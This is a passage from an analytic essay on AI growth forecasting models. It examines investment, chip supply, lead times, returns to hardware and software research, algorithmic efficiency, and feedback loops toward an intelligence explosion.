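Market structure also affects investment, though it is less clear in which direction. GATE has no competing firms, wages or interest rates, so it leaves out both lenders who would reduce investment by charging more for risky projects and firms that overspend because they're afraid of falling behind a rival.

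Epoch AI built two optional add-ons that address some of this. In the externality add-on, the planner underestimates the effect of research spending by a factor ξ, called the R&D wedge. With ξ = 10, every $10 of research appears to have the effect of $1. The planner makes one plan on this basis and sticks to it, even when research turns out better than expected. Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 barely changed investment in 2025, probably because it doesn't affect the apparent return to buying chips.

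In the uncertainty add-on, the planner considers several possible curves relating compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but some level off before full automation. The planner maximises expected value across the curves and rules out a curve once automation passes the level at which that curve flattens. Potlogea and Ho gave equal chances to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and reaching 100%. Together with the wedge, this uncertainty cut initial investment from 24% of gross world product to about 15%.

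That is still more than $16 trillion. The add-on also leaves out much of the uncertainty that investors face. Its planner doesn't know how far automation will go, but knows how much compute each step requires. Estimates of that requirement differ by more than 10 orders of magnitude, so a real investor could be wrong by decades about when the investment will pay off.

Potlogea and Ho mention other possible reasons for the difference, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits, and flaws in GATE that investors can see. They can't say which matters most, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. I'm wary of giving this evidence much weight, because the same default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

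### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). These totals include assets other than AI chips and exclude other companies' purchases, so they are a rough measure of AI investment. Still, the 2025 total is about a sixtieth of what GATE's planner would have spent. Even the combined total planned for 2026 is below the 1% of world GDP that Davidson allows for a single training run.

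However, spending has grown much faster than Davidson's rule, which has it doubling every three years. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the 77% rise in capital expenditure, and at either rate spending doubles roughly every 15 months. A few fast years don't refute his rule, because it covers the whole period from wake-up to AGI, but a forecast that starts today should probably begin with the faster rate and assume slower growth later.

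Investors also seem to have woken up before AI did anything close to 6% of cognitive work. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to GDP, which suggests about $3 trillion for 6%. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), and OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was reportedly near $70 billion in September (Axios 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The two figures add up to less than a twentieth of $3 trillion. Although revenue understates what customers gain, and Davidson's threshold includes tasks that AI could readily automate but hasn't yet, a modeller could reasonably move the wake-up earlier.

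Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. These figures are consistent, since spending 3.5 times as much at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute.

The annual growth factor for training compute has therefore been about twice that for the computing power of chips sold. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the growth comes from longer training runs. But the comparison suggests that the largest runs' share of the world's AI compute has roughly doubled each year, much as in Davidson's model after wake-up.

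### Final training runs, experiments and inference

A modeller can't use capital expenditure directly as D, because companies use the chips for several years and only some of that time goes to final training runs, which produce the models that developers release. Developers also run experiments to test new algorithms, which mainly increases S. They use a lot of compute for inference to serve customers, which brings in the revenue that justifies buying more chips.

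Published spending figures rarely separate these uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes for one calculation that training accounts for a tenth of research compute, which includes experiments but not inference. On that assumption, a developer with $10 billion of research compute would spend $1 billion on training and $9 billion on experiments.

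D can therefore grow faster than a company's total compute for a while. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that frontier developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another one to two years by moving compute into training, even if their total grew more slowly. OpenAI's total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If its research compute grew at the same rate, 5-fold growth in training compute would require the training share to rise 2.3-fold a year, from 10% to 100% in less than three years. The developer would have no compute left for experiments well before then, and algorithmic progress would slow.

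Training runs could grow more by drawing on the whole industry's compute. Epoch AI starts GATE with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and about 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI systems. The largest run is about 0.5% of that, so in principle a single run could grow 200-fold without any new chips. But one developer would have to take compute from almost everyone else.

### Lead times and supply limits

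More spending takes time to produce more compute. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes, at each scale of investment, to go from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

| Main constraint | One developer's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
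| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time. These delays accumulate if investors wait for the results of one expansion before paying for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and simple extrapolation would take it to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves that date to about 2035.

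Chip factories, or fabs, are the slowest constraint to ease. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced 1 to 2 million H100 GPUs in 2024, but a $300 billion investment might require tens of millions of GPUs or more. An existing fab can add equipment, but the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and longer to run well. A new fab in the United States has typically taken about two and a half years to build, not counting permits.

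Power is the other major constraint. The largest AI data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and large power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI's table leaves out memory, another possible constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply their processors with data, and only a few manufacturers make it, so a shortage could limit chip production even if TSMC had spare capacity.

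Companies can sometimes build much faster than these estimates suggest. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI now puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, near the middle of its earlier range. The 2025 analysis projected Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030. The newer dashboard projects that it will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre known in late 2026. Investors may also fund the next expansion before seeing results from the last one. Epoch AI allows that the effect of longer lead times on growth could be half as large as estimated, but still expects them to slow it.

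None of the three spending rules represents these delays well. Davidson considers fab construction when he chooses a three-year doubling time, and his model also includes a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips, but his doubling time stays the same however large spending gets. In GATE, the planner can always expand faster by paying higher adjustment costs, so a large enough budget can buy a new fab's output this year, when in reality the fab wouldn't exist yet. GATE's only absolute limit on compute comes from waste heat, at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, about two billion times one estimate of what the world's AI chips can already do.

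### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ is how strongly more experiments speed up algorithmic progress. β, which is unrelated to GATE's β, is how quickly that progress gets harder.

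In the long run, the second equation makes the growth rate of A equal to λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, steady growth in both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025 implies that

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research compute

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. This holds only if F is a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The same slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, with ten times the compute giving a horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the gains seemed to level off slightly at the highest levels of compute, and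 two families isn't much evidence.

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. Compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On this path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after growth slows. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

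The main assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the equations makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI researchers could multiply far faster than human staff, and if their labour can replace experiments, the delays from slower compute growth could be much shorter.

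The dates projected by Whitfill and colleagues already look too late, because they are based on time horizons doubling every seven months. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

Their theory also doesn't easily explain the faster growth in time horizons, because compute doesn't seem to have sped up to match. Epoch AI reports a steady trend in training compute, and growth in the computing power of chips sold fell from about 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Leading developers may have increased their research compute faster than the industry as a whole, or METR's measurements may be unreliable at long horizons. But algorithms may instead be improving for reasons other than more compute for experiments, in which case a compute slowdown would cause a shorter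 delay than these forecasts imply.

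## Estimating what research spending buys in better chips and algorithms

Research spending is harder to model than spending on chips, which raises a developer's compute fairly predictably even when supply is tight. Nobody knows beforehand how much better the next chip design or training method will be, so modellers use history, comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

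### The research equation

Davidson and Epoch AI both adapt Charles Jones's 1995 equation for productivity growth in the whole economy. For hardware price-performance, H, Epoch AI writes it as

(dH/dt)/H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of H, and I is annual spending on hardware research.

- λ sets how much faster progress gets when research spending rises. If λ is 1, twice the spending gives twice the growth rate. A value below 1 means that researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
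- φ sets how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. A positive value means that researchers find the easy ideas first ("fishing out"). A negative value means that earlier discoveries make later ones easier.
- θ is a constant that makes the equation match the growth rate at the start of the simulation.

Epoch AI's defaults for hardware are 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for φ. With these values, doubling research spending makes H grow about 10% faster, for example 30% a year instead of 27.5%. Once H itself has doubled, the same spending produces growth about 5% slower than before. (These growth rates are continuous, so a technology that doubles every year is growing at 69%.)

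Suppose that research spending grows at a constant rate, g(I), and that H has settled into a constant growth rate, g(H). The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Taking logarithms of the right side and differentiating gives

−φ × g(H) + λ × g(I) = 0

g(H) = (λ/φ) × g(I)

The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research. If it is 2, each doubling of research spending eventually brings two doublings of price-performance. Algorithmic efficiency, S, follows the same equation with its own parameters. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recommend this equation in *Estimating Idea Production* for any technology in which exponential growth of research should eventually lead to exponential progress.

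Growth can take decades to approach its long-run rate. Near that rate, the gap between current and long-run growth closes by a fraction λ × g(I) each year. If λ is 0.14 and spending grows 17% a year, the gap shrinks by 2.4% a year, so half of it remains after 29 years. Two models with the same λ/φ can therefore give very different forecasts for the next decade if one has a much higher λ.

### How much research Moore's law took

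Many growth models assume that φ is zero, in which case a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption on crops, medicine, individual firms and computer chips. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, then divided each technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

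Chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity. For nearly half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew 35% a year, as Moore's law describes. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by an average of 6.8% a year.

Even with this fall in productivity, the returns to research were high. Because chip density grew at a steady rate, the number of researchers must have grown about as fast as their productivity fell. Dividing the 35% growth rate of density by the 6.8% growth rate of researchers gives returns of about 5. This means the industry needed only about 15% more researchers for each of some 20 doublings in density.

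Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell almost everywhere else they looked. For seed yields, it fell by about 5% a year. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. In the United States economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23. This is good evidence that φ is usually positive.

However, the sample leans towards technologies with tidy data. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but couldn't work out which research to count, since better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Anyone estimating the returns to AI research has the same difficulty deciding which research to count.

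### Two estimates of the returns to chip research

Davidson fitted a model of this kind to GPU prices and hardware research spending. He found that each doubling of total research spending to date produces about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI gives his central estimate as 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1, based on GPUs from 2006 to 2022. His estimate is close to the one implied by Moore's law, but the two aren't independent, because they cover much of the same industry.

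Using cumulative spending amounts to choosing a value for λ. If H is proportional to cumulative spending to the fifth power, then

growth of H = 5 × (annual spending / cumulative spending)

This is Jones's equation with λ equal to 1 and φ equal to 1/5. Doubling the annual budget immediately doubles the growth rate, whereas in GATE it adds a tenth. (Davidson's full model also includes a penalty for researchers stepping on each other's toes, which puts it somewhere between the two.)

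Epoch AI started from Davidson's 5.2 and arrived at a much lower number in three steps:

1. It took λ to be about 0.4 for research labour. This estimate comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because the data on Stockfish were by far the best available.
2. It divided 0.4 by 5.2 to get φ = 0.0769.
3. It multiplied λ by 0.35 to convert from labour to money, which gave 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

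The returns to spending are then 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8. The factor of 0.35 means that doubling the research budget buys only 27% more research labour, since 2^0.35 is about 1.27. Some loss is likely because chip companies bid up salaries when they all try to hire at once, and the extra engineers may be less productive than those already working.

But 0.35 looks too low for a forecast covering decades. It implies that each doubling of the budget permanently raises the cost of a unit of research labour by 57%, even though high salaries should attract more people into chip design over time. Epoch AI allows any value from 0.25 to 1. It may also be double counting, because Davidson describes his 5 as a return to spending, not to labour. If his spending figures weren't adjusted for wages, the historical data would already include the loss that Epoch AI subtracts.

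To see how much this matters, suppose that hardware research spending either keeps growing at 5% a year, Davidson's estimate of recent growth in the cumulative total, or speeds up to 17%, his guess for the period after investors wake up. Ignoring any physical limits on chips, H improves over ten years by these amounts:

| Growth of annual research spending | Cumulative spending, returns of 5 | GATE's defaults |
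|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 12-fold | 13-fold |
| 17% a year | 67-fold | 16-fold |

The two versions give the same results as long as spending follows its old trend, because their parameters come from the same historical data, but they give different results for a research boom. After ten years of growth at 17%, the annual research budget is 5.5 times its starting size, yet in GATE this barely changes how good chips are.

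Even in the cumulative version, a spending boom takes a while to have much effect. Davidson calculates that if annual spending growth suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. He finds the resulting forecast a little slow, since research budgets could more than double at once, but he doubts that the industry could use so much extra money productively.

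GATE's low λ comes from a chess program that volunteers improve by editing code, which is a poor guide to the chip industry, where research needs laboratories, test production and factories. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs. That supports a λ well below 1, but it doesn't show that λ is 0.14 for semiconductors.

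### What a dollar of chips buys

The best recent data on H itself are Epoch AI's figures for 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the chips sold by their total cost, adjusted for inflation. This average rose by 49% a year over the period (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

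Three years is a short period, and one new generation of chips dominates it, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is also a gain of about 49% a year over nine years.

Older data show slower progress. *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that FLOP/s per dollar grew 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. The rate was 26% a year for the top GPUs and 40% for those that machine learning researchers typically used. GATE starts with the 2.5-year doubling time, so its hardware improves more slowly at first than recent chips have.

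A spending-weighted average can also diverge from the trend in the best available chip. Google's TPU v6e, which first appears in the sales data in late 2024, was still the most cost-effective chip at the end of 2025, with about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase. A best-chip trend would show no progress between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, while the average purchase became about 2.2 times as cost-effective. The average can outpace the best chip only while buyers are still switching to better chips, so over a decade or more the two should grow at similar rates.

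The weighted average also moves for reasons unrelated to research:

- **Profit margins.** Nvidia received about 80% of the spending in the last quarter, and its prices include a large margin. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, so Epoch AI counts what these cost to procure. If Nvidia halved its margin, H would rise without any engineer having improved anything.
- **Export rules.** Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 it took a tenth of all spending. Leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by 9%.
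- **Precision.** Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip gets no credit for working faster on less precise numbers. Developers who learn to train with lower precision gain more than this measure shows.

The weighted average is the right H for projecting the world's total compute, because it reflects what buyers pay for. A modeller estimating returns to research would prefer a measure of engineering progress alone, with chips priced on the same basis.

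Recent chip data can't yet settle whether returns are closer to 5 or 1.8. Growth of 49% a year is about 40% in continuous terms. In the long-run equation, that would require research to grow 8% a year if returns are 5, or 22% if they are 1.8. Choosing between them requires good data on research spending over time, and estimates of that spending are crude. Epoch AI gets its figure of $100 billion a year by taking Intel's $17.5 billion, assuming that the second-largest company spends half as much, the third-largest a third as much, and so on for 100 companies, then rounding up the total. This is a rough estimate for a single year, so it can't show how fast spending grew.

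### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and estimating how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. Estimates differ partly because researchers count different kinds of compute.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Training compute for AGI, deliberately set below measured trends | 1.3-fold |
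| Studies cited by Epoch AI | Training compute for a fixed level of accuracy | 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold |
| Crox's calculation | Training compute for frontier systems | 3.0-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score | About 3-fold |

Davidson's number is an assumption. Most studies of particular fields found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Bio Anchors in assuming that progress towards AGI would be slower, with a doubling time of 2.5 years. He estimates that assuming faster progress would move the forecast for AGI two to five years earlier.

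*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices instead of training runs. It combines archived prices for using language models with records of how many tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. Its largest sample, for a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models from April 2024 onwards. The paper estimates how the price of reaching a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

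The price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition among the companies that host these models should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the price decline by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3-fold a year.

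Inference and training efficiency can change at different rates, so this figure does not confirm the similar one for training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one, so that it costs less to run. Inference then becomes cheaper because the developer spent more on training. Counting all of that saving as growth in S would overstate how much the algorithms have improved.

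Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two, when they included models behind the frontier. They had only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and the uncertainty was wide enough to be consistent with no progress. So 3-fold a year is a reasonable central figure for recent progress, but it is less certain than the agreement between two methods suggests.

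GATE begins with S doubling every year and H growing 32% a year, which together add 0.42 OOMs of effective compute per dollar each year. Replacing these starting values with the recent rates, 3-fold growth for S and 49% for H, would raise the total to 0.65 OOMs a year. After five years, effective compute per dollar would be more than ten times higher than with GATE's starting values.

### Why one efficiency number isn't enough

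S is a single multiplier on compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that gains varied widely across performance levels. The price of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. They suggest that developers of stronger models may have made more use of techniques such as training small models to imitate large ones, or activating only part of a network for each input.

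These differences are between levels of performance, which don't correspond exactly to sizes of training run. The first model to reach a high score is often expensive and poorly optimised, so it is easy to make later models cheaper. Prices for weaker models may have fallen just as fast before 2024. Still, a forecaster who applied the average to all models would be badly wrong about both ends of the range.

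The gain from a new training method could depend on the scale of training. Suppose an old method's avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute, a new method's falls in proportion to C^−0.18, and the two perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the new method would do as well as the old one would with 16 times the compute.

If many real improvements work like this, researchers who test new methods on small models will underestimate how much those methods help large ones. S would also rise as training runs got bigger, even if nobody discovered anything new. A modeller who credited the whole increase to research would set the returns to research too high. Slower growth in compute would reduce measured algorithmic progress directly, as well as leaving researchers with less compute for experiments, and the forecast would miss the direct effect.

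### Returns to software research

For software, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, a quarter of his estimate for hardware. He calls the spending data behind the software estimate "shaky". Epoch AI reports that Erdil and colleagues also found returns of around 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess.

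Stockfish is the most useful of these cases because its developers have updated it frequently since 2013 and its playing strength is easy to measure. Erdil and colleagues measure its progress by how much less computing time it needs to play equally well. This lets them use Jones's equation, which wouldn't suit a chess rating that rises by a fixed number of points.

Even here, progress was irregular. In 2020 Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers introduced neural networks. A sudden gain like that tells a statistician little about how steady research effort pays off, yet it accounts for a noticeable part of the total. Erdil and colleagues therefore model progress as a random process with an upward trend, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. They compare four ways of estimating its parameters:

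- **Dividing growth rates.** The growth of the technology divided by the growth of research gives a quick estimate of λ/φ. It works only if both have been growing steadily for a long time.
- **Linear regression.** This uses an approximation of Jones's equation and needs a reasonable amount of data.
- **Maximum likelihood.** This finds the parameters under which the observed random path would be most probable. It works best when data are abundant.
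- **Bayesian inference.** This combines the data with prior beliefs, which helps when data are scarce but gives those beliefs more influence.

Better statistics can't make up for not knowing which measure of research input to use. Erdil and colleagues propose that any such measure should at least predict progress better than a model in which λ is zero, meaning that research has no effect. They often find that no available measure does. Research obviously does matter, so this failure shows how little information the data contain, and an estimate of λ may mostly reflect the modeller's prior beliefs.

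Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of returns, which can vary widely with the figures used. Davidson assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years and that returns are 1.25, which implies that research grew about 22% a year. The other rows below assume that efficiency triples each year, and they measure research input in different ways. The rows for OpenAI use the staff growth figure from Whitfill and colleagues and Epoch AI's estimate of growth in total compute spending.

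| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Measure of research input | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | Research spending, growing 22% a year | 1.25 |
| 3-fold a year | Research spending, growing 22% a year | 5 |
| 3-fold a year | OpenAI's staff, growing 1.6-fold a year | 2.3 |
| 3-fold a year | OpenAI's compute, growing 2.2-fold a year | 1.4 |

These estimates are rough, because the periods don't match and one company doesn't represent the whole field. But the spread between them illustrates a general point made by Erdil and colleagues, that when a field is new, a narrow measure of its inputs can grow much faster than a broad one. The leading AI companies have grown much faster than the worldwide number of computer scientists, and it isn't clear which group deserves credit for a new algorithm. Researchers and compute for experiments probably both matter, so any estimate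 that counts only one of them will include the other's contribution in its effect.

GATE's estimate is lower than all of these. Epoch AI divides 0.4 by 1.25 to get φ = 0.32 for software, and the same conversion from labour to money gives λ = 0.14. (One table in the paper gives 0.0625, but Epoch AI used 0.14 to calculate θ.) This makes the returns to spending only 0.44. For algorithms to keep doubling every year, which is GATE's starting pace, research spending would have to grow about 5-fold a year. If spending doubled each year, algorithms would improve about 16-fold in five years, compared with 32-fold at the starting pace.

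GATE also limits how far algorithms can improve. The default maximum is 10^4 times their 2025 efficiency in one part of the paper and 10^5 in another, and users can choose anything from 50 to 10^8. Epoch AI calls the number highly speculative. A calculation for image classifiers suggests 10 OOMs of improvement might be possible, and a comparison with the compute a human brain uses while growing up suggests 12. Epoch AI chose a more cautious default because algorithms have gained roughly 4 OOMs since 2014, and it considers another 4 more likely than not. At 3-fold improvement a year, algorithms would reach a 4-OOM limit in just over eight years, so the limit could slow progress well before AI reaches the compute requirement for full automation.

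A modeller should therefore give the returns to software research a wide distribution, from below 1 to perhaps 5, and vary λ separately. The modeller should also measure research input the same way throughout. Multiplying returns estimated from the number of researchers by growth in spending will make the forecast much too high, because some of the extra money goes to higher salaries. The correction for salaries would need rethinking if AI systems did the research, since a larger budget would then buy chips to run more of them instead of raising researchers' pay.

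## Modelling how AI feeds back into investment and research

The investment, chip and algorithm loops all start when AI can do more tasks, but they take very different amounts of time to produce more effective compute.

### The three loops and their delays

In the investment loop, a better model can do more tasks, firms adopt it, and their income rises. Some of that income pays for chips and data centres that developers use to train a still better model. Davidson ties spending directly to economic growth, so if AI raises the growth of the world economy from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

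Adoption and construction can each take years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The investment loop has therefore barely started in the world economy as a whole, but it is already running inside AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. Their investors also shorten the wait by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

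In the chip loop, AI helps engineers design better chips, though a new design has to wait for a fab that can make it. AI could also help fabs produce more chips, or help companies build fabs faster. Davidson multiplies AI's contribution to research by that of rising budgets, so if each doubles the research input, the total rises fourfold.

The algorithm loop can run on existing chips, so it doesn't have to wait for new factories. If AI finds a better training method, the developer can use it after testing it and training a new model, which may take months. Davidson expects developers to adopt AI quickly for their own research because they don't need to win over customers or regulators. He also assumes that AI can automate research on chips and algorithms somewhat more easily than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already be able to do 40% of research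 tasks.

Better software also improves every machine at once. In GATE, Epoch AI writes the change in the world's stock of effective compute, C, as

dC/dt = g(S) × C − δ_Q × C + I_q × H × S

As before, δ_Q is the depreciation rate and I_q is the value of new hardware at normal prices. The growth of S multiplies the whole stock, while H multiplies only new purchases.

Suppose developers own 100 units of compute, lose 30% of their stock each year, and spend enough to buy 50 new units a year. If S doubles, they immediately have the equivalent of 200 units. If H doubles instead, the same budget buys 100 units a year. They then have 37% more compute after one year than they would have had without the better chips, and 71% more after three years.

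Epoch AI's GATE model does not distinguish between research done by people and research done by AI systems, so automation speeds up research only by making the economy richer and further progress more valuable. In Davidson's model, AI systems also add directly to the research workforce.

### What partial automation does to output

To model these loops, Davidson needs to know how much output rises when AI does some tasks and people do the rest. He adapts a standard production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). In its simplest form, with many equally important tasks, it is

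Y = [a × M^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output and a is the share of tasks that AI does. M is the amount of work AI does on each of its tasks, and N is the amount people do on each of theirs. ρ determines how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ), so Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ gives an elasticity of 2/3. An elasticity below 1 makes tasks complements. For example, a company that can write unlimited code but can't test most of it won't release much more software.

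Suppose people do one unit of work on every task, so Y is 1, and AI then takes over half the tasks. People move to the other half and can do two units of work on each.

- If AI only matches them, M is also 2 and output doubles.
- If AI does ten times as much work per task as people do, M is 20 and output rises 4.6-fold.
- If AI labour is unlimited, M^ρ falls to zero and output is (0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) = 8.

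Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. More generally, automating a fraction a of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − a) and at most 1/(1 − a)^(1 − 1/ρ). When ρ is −0.5, the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
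| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The maximum is very sensitive to ρ. With half the tasks automated, it would be 4-fold if ρ were −1 and 64-fold if ρ were −0.2. Davidson describes his evidence for ρ as only weakly relevant. The range also assumes that displaced workers immediately move to the remaining tasks. If they left the workforce instead, automating half the tasks would multiply output by between 1 and 4.

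Davidson uses the same formula for research, replacing output with the amount of research done in a year. Automating 40% of research tasks would then multiply that amount by 1.7 to 4.6. The pace of progress wouldn't stay higher by the same factor, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

In his full model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks, and neither people nor AI can take these over. He makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AGIs without additional equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. For software research, the equivalent of equipment is compute for experiments.

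### When better algorithms speed up their own improvement

To see when the algorithm loop would accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, start from the research equation for algorithmic efficiency,

g(S) = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is research effort, λ is how much extra effort speeds up progress, and φ is how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose AI does all of the research, and running one AI researcher took c units of compute with the original algorithms. With Q units of compute available, the number of AI researchers is

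R = S × Q/c

Substituting this into the research equation gives

g(S) = constant × S^(λ − φ)

If the returns to research, λ/φ, exceed 1, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress accelerates. If they are below 1, progress slows down even though the AI workforce keeps growing. Davidson estimates the returns for software at 1.25, so the loop would accelerate, but estimates range from well below 1 to about 5.

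Small differences in returns around 1 greatly change the pace of progress. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. With returns of 1.25, each further doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take just under three years. With returns of 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and ten take more than twelve years.

Davidson thinks it more likely than not that software progress would accelerate this way once AGI arrived. He expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less, because AGI would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold.

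The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, but progress can also help when AI does only part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so cheaper AI labour eventually stops helping because the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Automating more of those tasks can help much more. Under Davidson's formula, the maximum boost is inversely proportional to the cube of the human share. If each doubling of S reduced that share by a fifth, it would multiply maximum research effort by 1.95 (1/0.8^3), nearly as much as if AI did all the research.

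### Whether experiments need too much compute

If a hundred times as many AI researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this constraint with another CES function:

R = [γ × X^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

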